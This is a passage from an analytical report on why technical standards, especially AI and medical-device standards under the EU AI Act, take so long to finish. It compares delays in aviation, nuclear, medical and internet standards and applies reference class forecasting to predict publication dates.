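| ISO TS 24971-2 | Risk management for machine learning | Committee draft in 2025 |
| IEC 63450 | Testing of AI-enabled devices | Enquiry draft in 2026 |
| IEC 63521 | Evaluating performance | In development in 2025 |
| IEC PAS 63621 | Managing data | In development in 2025 |
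| IEC TS 62366-3 | Usability | In development in 2025 |

Cepeda-Zapata and colleagues list the five international projects. The enquiry draft of IEC 63450 appears in DIN's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A Publicly Available Specification (PAS) is another type of document that needs less agreement than a full standard.

The first two rows are the most comparable, since both documents give guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. The British and American text came out at least two years before the international one could. Its writers may have started earlier, so this does not prove that they worked faster. But two national organisations can publish guidance without waiting for a ballot among dozens of countries. Of the two documents, only the British and American text was available to manufacturers designing products in 2024.

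International standards are especially useful to companies that sell in many countries, but regulators still have to accept them. IEC says that regulators recognise only around a third of the standards its medical committees publish as relevant to entering the market. According to Medtech Insight's *A Race Against Time*, Pat Baird, who works on software standards at Philips, has warned that AI standards may be out of date by the time committees have written them and regulators have recognised them. He responded by gathering the most important existing standards for companies and regulators to build on.

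IEC 63450 is the furthest along of the international projects whose stage in 2026 is known. Germany's public consultation on it ran from 24 July to 24 September 2026. IEC says it set up "multiple projects" on AI in medical devices in 2023 and expected the first publications in 2026. If IEC 63450 was one of them, it took between two and a half and three and a half years to reach enquiry. It would also reach the new 36-month limit by the end of December 2026, leaving about three months after the German consultation to answer the comments and complete a final draft. The committee would probably need an extension. Any Technical Specification that IEC registered in 2023 is in a worse position because the new rules don't allow extensions for Technical Specifications.

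## Why projects stall, and what shortens them

People who work on late standards usually blame someone else's part of the process. CEN and CENELEC point to the Commission's legal checks, the Commission points partly to the quality of the drafts, and the Dutch critics of IEC 62304 pointed to a team that would not deal with their comments. The AI, aviation, nuclear and medical projects provide a rough test of seven common explanations for delay. Each fits at least one slow project but also has some evidence against it.

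| Proposed cause | Where it fits | What counts against it | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreed way to measure safety | ED-324, on machine learning in aircraft | The nuclear risk standard had a mature method and still took 55 months | Project dates, few cases |
| Conflicting commercial interests | Internet standards, 1993 to 2003 | Internet documents that gave companies little to fight over also slowed down | Statistics on 1,166 documents |
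| Growing scope | First revision of IEC 62304 | IEEE 7009 lost part of its scope and still took seven years | Drafts and national objections |
| Too few experienced drafters | Second revision of IEC 62304, with about 25 active experts | The committee for ED-324 had more than 500 members | Participants' accounts |
| A law that changes during drafting | AI Act standards | Medical device standards were late although their law was final | Dates, two cases |
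| Legal checks | European harmonised standards | Drafting has not clearly slowed since the checks became stricter | Averages without controls |
| Rival or linked projects | The nuclear shutdown standard, which waited for another standard | The AI logging standard has two parent committees and is ahead of the usual pace | Participants' accounts and dates |

The lack of an agreed method mainly delays the first complete draft. It explains later delays less well, as the nuclear risk standard showed.

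The changing law certainly delayed JTC 21. But the medical device standards were late even though their law was final, because the request for them came years afterwards. Waiting for a law's final text avoids rewriting the standards but delays the start of work on them.

Almost all the evidence on the shortage of drafters comes from people within the standards system. In a response to the EU's Single Market Strategy, CEN and CENELEC (2025) called experts' lack of awareness and knowledge of standardisation one of the biggest barriers to taking part. The European Commission also mentions that technical experts are ageing. Both explanations are plausible, but neither shows that committees with more experienced editors finish sooner. The number of people who draft text probably matters more than the number who attend meetings. Even so, nine months after the boards of CEN and CENELEC called for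 a small drafting group, most of the standards for the AI Act were still in development.

### Commercial conflict at the IETF

Only commercial conflict has a strong statistical study behind it. Simcoe (2012), in *Standard Setting Committees*, examined the IETF, which writes the internet's technical standards, during the decade when companies moved in. Private-sector participants made up about half of the total in 1993 and more than 80% by 2001. One committee, on instant messaging, received proposals from both Microsoft and AOL while they were fighting over that market. (The figures below come from Simcoe's 2010 manuscript and may differ slightly from the printed version.)

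Simcoe starts with a simple model of a committee in which each member backs a different proposal and the proposals improve over time. Everyone gains from a better standard, but the member whose proposal wins gains extra, for instance by not having to redesign a product. The committee keeps working until one proposal is good enough for all members to accept. Some delay is useful because it produces a better standard. Delay becomes excessive when winning is valuable and the winner has no cheap way to compensate the losers, who then do better by holding out.

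To test this, Simcoe collected 3,521 drafts submitted to IETF working groups between 1993 and 2003, and followed them until June 2008. He set aside 920 that had never gone through a revision, of which the IETF published only 79. The other 2,601 ended as follows:

| Outcome | Drafts | Average days from first to last version |
|---|---|---|
| Published as a standard | 1,053 | 774 |
| Published as another type of document | 553 | 595 |
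| Expired | 933 | 487 |
| Still open in June 2008 | 62 | |

Fewer than one in three of the original 3,521 drafts became standards, even if we count all 79 of the unrevised drafts that reached publication. This is far below SC 42's 26 out of 26, but posting an IETF draft takes much less support than registering an ISO project. Dropping a draft can also be sensible. Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino (2025), in *Learning When to Quit*, model it as a choice authors make as they learn whether their project is likely to become a standard.

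Companies may be drawn to subjects that are harder anyway, so simply comparing commercial and academic committees would be misleading. Simcoe instead used the documents that the IETF publishes without endorsing, such as experiments and advice on implementation, as a baseline. These go through the same process, often in the same committee, but nobody has to comply with them, so companies have little reason to fight over them. The time they take shows roughly how long the committee would have taken without conflict.

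Simcoe measured commercial involvement with what he calls the "suit-to-beard" ratio. It is the share of email domains on a group's mailing list that belonged to .com or .net organisations in the year before the draft arrived. His basic equation is:

days = αS + βC + τ(S × C) + controls

S is 1 for a standard and 0 for an unendorsed document, and C is the commercial share in percentage points. The coefficient β captures anything that makes commercial committees slower at all their work, such as complex technology. Conflict should cause an extra delay for standards alone, which τ measures. The controls include the year, technical area, draft length and committee workload.

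Across 773 standards and 393 other documents, τ was 7.8 days per percentage point, with a standard error of 1.9. The commercial share rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies 234 extra days, or nearly eight months, for a typical standard.

The size of the effect depends on the method. When Simcoe compared only documents from the same working group, the effect fell to 5.4 days per point. It rose to 12.3 days when he allowed for authors moving a controversial standard to the unendorsed track. He inferred the authors' original intent from words such as "must" and "shall" in the first version. When he used only standards, with no comparison group, the effect was 4.2 days. The estimates therefore range from about four to 12 months, and all of them show a delay.

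The effect was strongest for standards close to the applications companies were developing, and weaker for the established basic protocols underneath. Drafts with academic or non-profit authors took about five months longer, relative to unendorsed documents, than those by company authors alone, but this difference was not statistically significant within working groups. Simcoe suggests that academic and non-profit authors have less to offer in a compromise.

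The time needed to develop a standard at the IETF grew by 49 days a year, while the time for unendorsed documents grew by 31. If companies do not fight over unendorsed documents, as the study assumes, then most of the slowdown in standards came from something other than conflict, perhaps longer queues for review.

Eight months is about a fifth of SC 42's median project length, so a similar effect alone could not explain a seven-year AI project. But the effect could be larger for safety standards. Internet companies need common protocols for their products to work together, so nearly all of them want a standard eventually. An AI company might prefer no safety standard at all, and the IETF data can't show how long such a company would keep opposing one.

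### Do legal checks explain the delay?

In their 2026 policy brief, CEN and CENELEC call the extra procedures for harmonised standards the "main drivers of longer timelines". They mean the checks by consultants who review drafts for the Commission, the Commission's own quality reviews, and citation. As evidence, they compare harmonised standards with ordinary ones. Using their drafting times and the Commission's figures for the other steps, the gap breaks down as follows, in years:

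| Part of the gap | Developed in Europe | Based on ISO or IEC work |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing and accepting the request | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Extra drafting time | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Offering the text and citing it | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Total | 3.5 | 4.8 |

If the checks cause all the extra drafting time, then the checks and the final steps together account for 1.7 of the 3.5 years for standards developed in Europe, just under half. The request, which is not a check, accounts for the rest. For standards based on ISO or IEC work, the checks and final steps account for 3.0 of 4.8 years, about 62%. So even on generous assumptions, the claim holds for only one of the two groups.

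Those assumptions probably attribute too much to checks and citation, because harmonised standards may cover harder subjects, which committees would argue over for longer even without checks. If harder subjects account for half the extra drafting time on international texts, the share due to checks and citation falls to about 44%.

The difference between the two columns partly supports CEN and CENELEC. An ISO committee writes for the whole world, and its text may fit EU law badly. A consultant's objection can then force Europe to renegotiate wording with countries that have no interest in EU law. This would explain why the same kind of check delays international texts more, although they may also cover harder subjects.

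The Commission has added controls over the last ten years in response to court rulings, but average drafting times show no clear slowdown. This suggests that the controls are not a large burden, though the comparison is rough because other things changed too. EN 18286 provides another hint, since its drafting took the average time even without reviews by outside consultants.

A convincing test would use Simcoe's method to compare harmonised and ordinary standards from the same committees. CEN and CENELEC have the dates needed for this. They could also check whether drafts that fail a consultant's review finish later than similar drafts that pass.

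The European Commission spreads the blame more widely. Its 2025 evaluation lists five root causes:

- Procedural hurdles.
- Recurrent quality problems in drafts, combined with the stricter controls.
- Growing pressure on the standards bodies from new laws and market needs.
- Poor communication and coordination.
- Too little use of digital tools.

The evaluation's summary does not estimate how much time each item adds, and it relies heavily on a supporting study, workshops and talks with participants. Still, the second item is a more convincing explanation than checks alone. A check mainly adds time when the reviewer objects to something, so the draft's quality and the reviewer's strictness both matter. The Commission also notes that CEN, CENELEC and ETSI may lack an incentive to work faster, because it can send its requests only to them.

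### Skipping the final vote

CEN and CENELEC are changing their rules for all European standards in two steps, on a timetable set out in their *Improving the EN Development Process*. From the fourth quarter of 2026, the vote on a new project and the formal vote at the end will each normally last four weeks. Translation will run alongside the enquiry and the formal vote instead of delaying them.

From the first quarter of 2027, a working group can start writing while members are still voting on the project. A draft that passes its enquiry will go straight to publication by default. The committee must consider all the comments, and the draft still needs a formal vote if the committee agrees to any technical change. The committee has six weeks to choose the next step, and if it doesn't reply, the head office publishes the text.

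This default is more cautious than the exceptional measures for the AI Act, which let a draft skip the formal vote even when countries wanted technical changes. But it still gives a hurried committee a reason to leave technical changes for the next edition.

Drafting takes about 37 months on average. Starting to write during the first vote saves about a month, and skipping the last vote saves at least another. These changes will help most with standards that nobody disputes. They would not have rescued EN 18286 or the first IEC 62304 revision, because both failed at enquiry and only drafts that pass enquiry skip the last vote by default.

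### Narrower scopes and ready-made drafts

Cutting the scope helps with the disputes that stop projects. The aviation committee and the IEEE fail-safe group both dropped their hardest material along the way. It is hard to say how much time either cut saved, because committees usually narrow a project when it is already in trouble. The drawback is that postponed work can stay unfinished for a long time. The nuclear standard for shut-down reactors, one of the parts left for later, was still missing more than 20 years after the main text. A narrow scope works best when the committee says what will happen to the rest, as SC 42 did with functional safety.

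Ready-made drafts save less time than one might expect, judging by NIST's zero drafts and the European standards based on ISO or IEC texts. CEN and CENELEC still plan a "Standardization Hub" to bring in good documents from outside organisations. The hub is most likely to help when a document already has broad support, because a finished text does not settle disagreements about what a standard should require.

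A neutral referee might help more. Farrell and Simcoe's *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* models consensus as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up. Waiting helps select the better proposal, but the paper shows that a neutral outsider who can break deadlocks may do better than waiting or choosing at random, even without knowing which proposal is best. The independent chairs of the EU's Code of Practice had a similar role and finished in nine months. This is a theoretical result with one loosely matching case, but ISO could easily try it on a few stuck projects.

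### Automatic cancellation and deliberate delay

The 36-month limit at ISO and IEC should remove projects unlikely to finish, like the first IEC 62304 revision, and free their volunteers for other work. It would also have threatened good projects such as ISO/IEC 42001.

The limit may also reward deliberate delay. A company that prefers no standard used to have to pay experts to object for as long as the project continued. Now it only has to hold out until a known date. Supporters now have a reason to make concessions early, so the company gains whether the result is a weaker standard or none.

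The consensus rules weaken this tactic, because one company cannot block a draft on its own and the committee can revive a cancelled project. But a few determined delegations can use up months with comments that the committee has to answer. The limit took effect only in October 2026, so there are no data yet on how often this happens.

If a project misses the ISO limit, no standard is produced, which is what a company trying to block one wants. By contrast, companies that wanted to avoid rules written by the Commission had a reason to want the Code of Practice finished by its deadline.

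### The October 2026 proposal

The Commission's proposal of 6 October 2026 would change that for EU standards. It aims to cut average development time from six years to four, and Bonini (2026), in *Norme tecniche per le imprese, la proposta di regolamento*, reports expected savings of €300 million a year. Clearer deadlines alone are unlikely to achieve much, since JTC 21 had a clear due date and missed it. The more important parts of the proposal give the Commission alternatives when a standard is late.

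One alternative is common specifications. These are implementing acts that the Commission can adopt if the standards bodies deliver inadequate standards or none at all, according to *Omnibus packages* by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standardisation. The AI Act already allows them, and a separate bill would extend them to more product laws. Legislators were still negotiating that bill in March 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

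Common specifications would help most when a committee is deadlocked over a choice that officials could reasonably make for it. They would help less when nobody knows how to measure the relevant property. For example, officials could write a rule on the robustness of neural networks faster than a committee could, but they would lack the same research on how to measure it.

The other main alternative is to let outside organisations do some of the technical work when a need is urgent or highly specialised. This responds to the Commission's finding about weak incentives, because CEN, CENELEC and ETSI would face competition. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, written for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology, Adach (2026) welcomes the proposal and expects open source communities to benefit significantly.

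The proposal would also let interim documents support conformity. If this includes Technical Specifications, companies could get legal certainty sooner. A specification takes 24 months on average, about 13 months less than a harmonised standard developed in Europe. If the other steps stayed at their current speed, the whole process would take about 4.5 to 4.7 years. If a specification took 18 months, which CEN and CENELEC consider possible, the total would be 4.0 to 4.2 years. Meeting the four-year target would therefore also require faster requests, unless nearly every text became a quickly written specification.

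CEN and CENELEC support faster standards but think several parts of the proposal could weaken the system, according to Zazoom's *CEN e CENELEC intervengono sulla proposta della Commissione UE per la revisione* (2026), an Italian news summary. They want to strengthen the system without fragmenting it. Industry associations had already objected to the separate bill in their *Joint statement on the Commission’s proposal on Common Specifications*, arguing that it would create a parallel structure. Fragmentation is a real risk because two organisations could write conflicting texts for the same product, though CEN and CENELEC also have an obvious interest in keeping competitors out.

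Small firms have less to gain from protecting the existing bodies, so their similar worry deserves more weight. Three of their organisations say in a press release, EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), that common specifications and outside bodies should remain a strict last resort. They also worry that free access to standards, another part of the proposal, will take money from the programmes that pay for their experts. In their reading, the proposal seems to limit their representatives to standards the Commission has requested, which would exclude them from most European standards. They welcome the citation of Technical Specifications because it could give small companies a presumption of conformity sooner. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published by the same three organisations on 3 December, calls for stronger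 representation of small firms.

The technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE argued before the proposal that no full revision was needed. Its *A European standardisation system fit for global influence* (2025) locates the real problems in "implementation, not legislation", including how the Commission divides responsibility for standards among several departments. Recent experience partly supports this view, since the Commission and the standards bodies have shortened the final steps without a new law, but these changes affected only the paperwork. Allowing the Commission to send its requests to other organisations would need new legislation.

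## Which of these histories resembles AI

The causes of delay suggest that a forecast for a new AI standard is best based on past projects that faced the same obstacles, even if they come from an industry that looks nothing like AI. Nuclear reactors and advanced AI models could both cause a disaster, but that resemblance does little to help predict how long a committee will take to agree on a text.

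### What counts as a likeness

Six features matter most when comparing these histories with AI. Two concern the technology: whether people have an accepted way to measure its safety, and how quickly it changes. Rapid change can make a draft standard out of date before it is published.

Breadth of use matters because a standard for a widely used technology has to satisfy more people. MITRE (2023), a US research organisation, told NIST that technologies used in many sectors may need more consensus-building, and that strictly regulated markets may need a more rigorous and detailed process. Legal compulsion therefore matters too. The number of firms involved and the rivalry between them also matter, as the IETF's slower commercial committees showed.

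The last feature is whether the committee is revising an old standard or starting a new one. A committee starting a new standard has to settle the basic concepts, but a revision is not necessarily quicker, as IEC 62304 showed. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) says that a new standard usually takes about three years and an update often takes more than five, though the second figure may include years when nobody was working on the text.

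Two projects can match on these features and still differ in detail. Gentner and Forbus (2025), who study reasoning by analogy, call differences that play corresponding roles in two cases "alignable differences". For example, the FAA's recognition of an aviation standard and the Commission's citation of a European one are different procedures, but both add a wait after publication.

### Scoring four histories

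Projects within an industry differ too much for the industry to get a single score, so the table scores one project or group of projects from each: the aviation standard on machine learning, the ASME standard on nuclear risk assessment, the second edition of IEC 62304 on medical software, and the internet standards of 1993 to 2003. Scores run from 0 to 2, and the first column explains what a 2 means. A high total would not mean that a project was slow.

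| Feature | Aviation | Nuclear | Medical devices | Ordinary IT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement (2 = no agreed method) | 2: the committee had to invent part of the method | 0: engineers had used the method for over 20 years | 1: auditors can check the process but cannot predict failures | 0: engineers can test whether two programs exchange data correctly |
| Technical change (2 = faster than drafting) | 1: AI changes fast, but the first edition covers only models that have stopped learning | 0: reactors run for decades | 1: phone apps and networked devices spread between editions | 2: the web grew up during the same decade |
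| Breadth (2 = almost any industry) | 0: aviation only | 0: power reactors only | 1: devices, hospital systems and apps | 1: every industry uses the protocols, but each has a narrow job |
| Firms (2 = strong rivals with much to gain) | 1: many firms, but all need regulators to accept the result | 0: operators shared an interest in keeping their existing assessments | 1: many firms, though the known objections came from countries | 2: companies such as Microsoft and AOL were fighting over markets |
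| Legal compulsion (2 = hard to sell or operate without it) | 2: regulators approve every design | 2: the NRC licenses every plant | 2: regulators expect this standard or something equivalent | 0: companies can generally ignore them |
| New or revised (2 = new) | 2: no earlier standard covered the subject | 2: the first standard for the method | 0: it revises a text from 2006 | 1: a mixture of new protocols and updates |

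Some of these scores are debatable. The nuclear score for measurement, for instance, is generous, because two competent teams can reach different answers for the same plant. But they would at least agree on what kind of analysis to do, and the aviation committee could not assume that agreement.

### How ready the AI subjects are

The same scale can describe AI projects that have not started yet. Two useful examples to contrast are a new standard for testing the most capable models and a revision of the existing standards on how a company manages AI risk.

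Work on "standards readiness" helps with the scores. O'Sullivan and Dodin's (2012) study of British standardisation found general recognition that different types of standard suit different phases of a technology. ANSI later drafted five phases. *Standards Readiness Phases* (DeJong Bernat, 2024) calls them premature, exploratory, planning, development and implementation. In the exploratory phase, people start benchmarking and look at standards for similar technologies. In the planning phase, they map the gaps and work on terminology. ANSI's *Draft Notional Phases of Standards Readiness* warns that the phases are not final.

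These phases can mislead a forecaster because they mostly describe what people are doing. For example, SC 42 has registered a specification on red teaming, so the subject is formally in development whether or not anyone knows how to do red teaming well.

NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) looks more directly at the science. It sorts subjects into three tiers:

- Urgently needed and ready for standardisation, such as terminology and risk management.
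- Needed, but requiring more scientific work, such as measuring how much energy AI models use.
- Needed, but requiring significant foundational work, such as techniques for explaining a model's decisions.

The top tier is less ready than its name implies because NIST also weighed urgency and the value of international involvement. It put all testing methods in this tier while admitting that several need more study, including red teaming, measuring how well safeguards work, and choosing tests for safety risks. NIST warns in the plan that a standard written ahead of the science may turn out "technically incoherent".

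NIST made these judgements in July 2024, and the April edition (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025) has only minor editorial changes. But *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) still lists technical safety and evaluation among the weaker areas of governance, so a 2 for measurement remains fair.

Risk management has a better foundation. NIST considers ISO/IEC 23894, ISO/IEC 42001 and its own framework a strong basis, and thinks such process documents are especially important while good measurements are missing. It also says organisations need more help in deciding how much risk to tolerate. Pouget and Zuhdi also found that the existing texts contain instructions for companies to set criteria for acceptable risk but no meaningful guidance on how to do so.

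| Feature | Testing the most capable models | Company risk management |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 2: experts disagree about what would show that a model is safe | 1: auditors can check a process, but not whether the tolerated risk is right |
| Technical change | 2: new models appear much faster than standards | 1: the risks change quickly, but responsibilities and reviews do not |
| Breadth | 2: people use the models for almost anything | 2: any company may use AI |
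| Firms | 2: a few strong rivals, whose models a test could help or harm | 1: many firms, with little to gain from particular wording |
| Legal compulsion | 1: EU law sets duties, but companies can show compliance in other ways | 1: few laws require it, but following it can help in court |
| New or revised | 2: new | 0: revised |

Two of these scores need explaining. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that only a few firms build the most advanced systems. That could make agreement easier, but the firms compete so directly that a 2 seems right. On legal compulsion, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that voluntary AI standards already carry some legal force in the United States, because courts judge negligence by what was reasonable and not just by what was common.

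### The two rankings

A history and an AI project get 2 points for each feature, minus the difference between their scores on it. A perfect match on all six features gives 12 points. Aviation and the testing standard, for example, get 2 points for measurement, 1 for technical change, 0 for breadth, 1 for firms, 1 for legal compulsion and 2 for being new, for a total of 7.

| History | Testing the most capable models | Company risk management |
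|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 7 | 6 |
| Ordinary IT | 7 | 6 |
| Medical devices | 5 | 10 |
| Nuclear | 3 | 4 |

Medical devices are by far the closest match to AI for risk management, but they rank third for testing. The testing ranking also depends on how the features are weighted. The table below shows the results when the weight of each feature is doubled in turn.

| Feature counted twice | Aviation | Ordinary IT | Medical devices | Nuclear |
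|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 9 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Technical change | 8 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Breadth | 7 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Firms | 8 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Legal compulsion | 8 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| New or revised | 9 | 8 | 5 | 5 |

The choice between aviation and IT matters a great deal. The aviation committee has worked for more than seven years without publishing its standard, while published internet standards took just over two years on average from first to last version. Measurement should probably get more weight than commercial conflict, because the lack of a method seems to delay standards by years and commercial conflict only by months. That would put aviation first, but the judgement depends on very few cases, so it would be unwise to drop the internet standards altogether.

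Aviation matches the testing standard at least as well as nuclear does on every feature, so no weighting of the features can rank nuclear higher. For the same reason, no weighting can rank another history above medical devices for risk management.

Changing the project being scored affects the ranking more than changing the weights. JTC 21's draft on risk management is a new text written to support a law, so it scores 2 on both of the last two features. Aviation and medical devices then tie on 9 points, nuclear gets 7, and ordinary IT drops to last place with 5. If the Commission requested a standard on testing the most capable models, that standard would score 2 for legal compulsion. This would also break the tie between aviation and ordinary IT, giving aviation 8 points and ordinary IT 6.

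### Whether other industries are a useful guide

People have long looked to other industries for confidence that standards can work for AI. Cihon pointed out in *Standards for AI Governance* (2019) that international standards bodies had spread cybersecurity practices to nearly 160 countries and written safety standards for nuclear energy. Cihon expected market incentives to produce standards for AI products, but thought those incentives were too weak to get companies to adopt standards for fundamental research. The leading AI research organisations most concerned about the risks were also absent from the standards committees. SC 42 has since published many documents but set no minimum level of safety, which fits this account fairly well.

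Current supporters of borrowing from other industries disagree about how much AI can borrow. Kierans and colleagues distinguish three camps. The first thinks companies can apply the control systems of safety-critical industries to advanced AI with minor changes. The second has tested methods that engineers use to trace how an aircraft or medical device might fail, and found that they reveal hazards in machine learning but must be combined with continuous monitoring after release. The third, which Kierans and colleagues favour, would choose a different tool for each kind of harm.

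A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and describes their later spread to healthcare and high-rise buildings. AI companies could adopt the format next month, but they would still lack the tests needed to produce the evidence. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) suggests that it will be hard to reach the level of certainty that nuclear uses of AI require with traditional safety cases.

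Opponents of the comparison stress that the older standards can be very exact. *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023) notes that the US standard for children's car seats even specifies the temperature for washing the test dummies' clothes. Such detail is possible because people understand the tests. Pouget and Zuhdi say most machine learning systems are more like the human body than an engine, since nobody can take them apart and check each component. General-purpose models are even harder to write standards for, because conventional risk standards are designed for products with a specific intended use.

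Pouget and Zuhdi also give evidence that AI is not always the obstacle. Between 2015 and March 2020, 240 AI-based medical devices gained European approval even though no standard covered AI in such devices. Most did one narrow task with a well-defined dataset, so regulators understood them well enough to judge them. This supports scoring breadth separately from measurement.

Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues (2023) found in *Repurposing the Wheel* that a shortcut for approving medical devices transfers badly to AI. The FDA can approve a device more quickly if it is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one. AI developers keep adjusting their models, and nobody can reliably predict the effects, so similarity to an approved model is weak evidence of safety. Their workshop included cybersecurity because it shares many of AI's problems, including fast-changing methods and deliberate attackers.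 One lesson was to update standards in small steps, which would suit AI better than the long gaps between editions of medical standards.

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues more broadly that AI strains every inherited model of governance, and that people stay in an "analogy trap" because they misunderstand what AI has become. This is a reasonable warning against copying a whole regulatory system. But a forecast only needs histories that share with AI the conditions that make committees slow, and the scores can record AI's generality and pace as differences.

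The nuclear comparison is especially popular, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use it. Critics object that AI is progressing quickly, that private companies dominate it and that people don't agree about its risks. Hatz replies that the comparison can still provide useful concepts, help people avoid past mistakes and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, none of which requires a close match. That defence is convincing for policy but not for forecasting, because borrowing a duration from a past project requires a close match and the nuclear standard is a poor match for AI.

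The six features leave out how much harm a failure could do because all three safety-critical industries also have strong regulators, so the four histories don't show the effects of harm and regulation separately. Supporters of the nuclear comparison could object to this omission, but nuclear would still be last if harm were a seventh feature. If the testing standard and the three safety-critical industries scored 2 for harm and ordinary IT scored 0, aviation would lead with 9 points, medical devices and IT would have 7 each, and nuclear would have 5.

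Which history best resembles AI depends on the purpose of the comparison. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) thinks a nuclear-style system might suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor, while the internet's model might suit low-risk AI. Those criteria concern how to control a technology, so nuclear power could be the best model for an international AI treaty and still be the worst for predicting when a standards committee will finish.

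### Choosing the comparison before the answer

A company that opposes a deadline can cite the aviation committee's seven years, and a minister who has promised quick results can cite the internet. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this kind of dispute "reference class tennis". Each side believes its own comparison is the obvious one. The objection, as LessWrong Wiki's *Outside view* summarises it, is that neither side can settle the matter.

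Choosing an example within an industry leaves just as much room for bias. If the table used DO-178C, the 2011 revision of the ordinary aviation software standard, instead of the machine learning standard, aviation's score for measurement would fall to 0 because the industry already agreed on the basic method, and its score for being new would also fall to 0. Aviation would drop from joint first to joint last with nuclear for the testing standard, on 3 points.

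The remedy is to write down the features, scales, weights and examples before looking up how long anything took, and then have a second person calculate the result. *Structured analogies for forecasting* tested a similar division of labour, in which experts listed past cases and rated their similarity, and an administrator derived the forecast. Across eight conflicts, 46% of these forecasts were accurate, compared with 32% for experts working without the procedure. The gain may not carry over from predicting how a conflict will end to predicting a publication date, but the procedure takes little effort and makes it harder to adjust the scores to suit a conclusion.

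Using more than one comparison also helps, as *Multitudinous outside views* recommends. For the testing standard, that means using both the aviation project and the internet standards, but giving aviation more weight.

The scores here only partly meet this test, because the outcomes of all four histories were already known. The six features also come from these histories, so a good fit to them isn't evidence that the features predict anything. A fairer trial would be to have people who don't know the outcomes score a few dozen other standards projects, then check whether the projects they rate as similar took a similar time.

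## How to forecast whether and when a standard will be finished

After choosing comparable projects, a forecaster can use their record to make a starting estimate that doesn't depend on the committee's own plan. This method, called reference class forecasting, goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued in the late 1970s that people planning a project think about its particular steps and neglect how long similar projects took.

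In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman describes leading a team in Israel that was writing a school textbook on judgement and decision-making. The team's members guessed that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert, whose own guess had been as optimistic as everyone else's, said that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. The book took eight more years.

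Kahneman and Tversky proposed moving the team's estimate towards the average for its class, by an amount that depends on how well such estimates have predicted outcomes before:

forecast = class average + r × (team's estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between past estimates and outcomes. If comparable standards took 42 months on average, the committee expects to take 24 months, and r is 0.3, the forecast is 42 + 0.3 × (24 − 42), or about 37 months. Calculating r requires old estimates, but public records often keep only the latest estimated completion date.

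Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a procedure. A planner picks a class of past projects, works out the spread of their results, and places the new project within that spread. Under guidance that he helped write for the British transport department in 2004, planners of a rail project had to add 40% to their cost estimate for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance. The spread matters as much as the average because a company preparing for a standard may want a date by which the standard has an 80% chance of being finished.

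### Why committees' own dates run early

Planners usually give each step the time it takes when nothing goes wrong. If a project has five steps and each has an 80% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all five do is only 33%. A committee can sometimes make up the time lost on a late step, but its schedule rarely has much slack.

A set of standards is less likely to be finished on time than a single standard, because the set is complete only when its slowest text is. Suppose ten texts each have an 80% chance of being ready by a certain date. If their delays are independent, the chance that all ten will be ready by then is about 11%. Texts from the same committee share causes of delay, so the true chance would be higher, but still well below 80%.

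Flyvbjerg also separates honest optimism from dates that people give for strategic reasons. Standards bodies have a motive to give strategic dates, because if they tell the Commission that a date is impossible, it may write its own rules or look for another supplier. This may be one reason they usually accept requests even when they doubt the date.

The forecasts for the AI Act standards are a small test of these explanations. Publication forecasts should be compared with publication dates, since citation comes months later. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that every requested standard except EN 18286, on quality management, was then still in development. Several forecasts concerned EN 18286 or the first standards to appear. In slides for national governments, Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), the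 committee projected the first standards for the second half of 2026. The distributor iTeh Standards also lists expected publication dates in its sales catalogue, and copies of the entry for EN 18286 survive from December 2025 and June 2026.

| Forecast | Expected publication | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole set, request of May 2023 | April 2025 | Unfinished in October 2026 | At least 17 months late |
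| Whole set, committee chair, August 2024 | End of 2025 | Unfinished in October 2026 | At least 9 months late |
| Most of the set, internal timeline, May 2025 | Soon after 2 August 2026 | One text finished by October 2026 | At least 2 months late |
| First standards, committee slides, September 2025 | Second half of 2026 | July 2026 | None |
| EN 18286, catalogue, December 2025 | 31 January 2027 | July 2026 | 6 months early |
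| EN 18286, catalogue, June 2026 | 4 August 2026 | July 2026 | Less than a month early |

Forecasts for the whole set were all too optimistic, while those for the leading text were either right or too cautious. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also correctly gave 2026 as the date for the first standards. The forecasts for the leading text were more accurate partly because they were made later, when a draft was complete or nearly so. The rest of the difference is probably because a set isn't finished until its slowest text is. The best-run text can be finished on schedule even when the set is years late, so a forecast should always name the text it is about.

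Committees also misjudged when drafts would reach enquiry. The quality management draft entered enquiry later than forecast. CEN-CENELEC had expected the risk management draft to follow soon, but it entered more than six months later, in May 2026.

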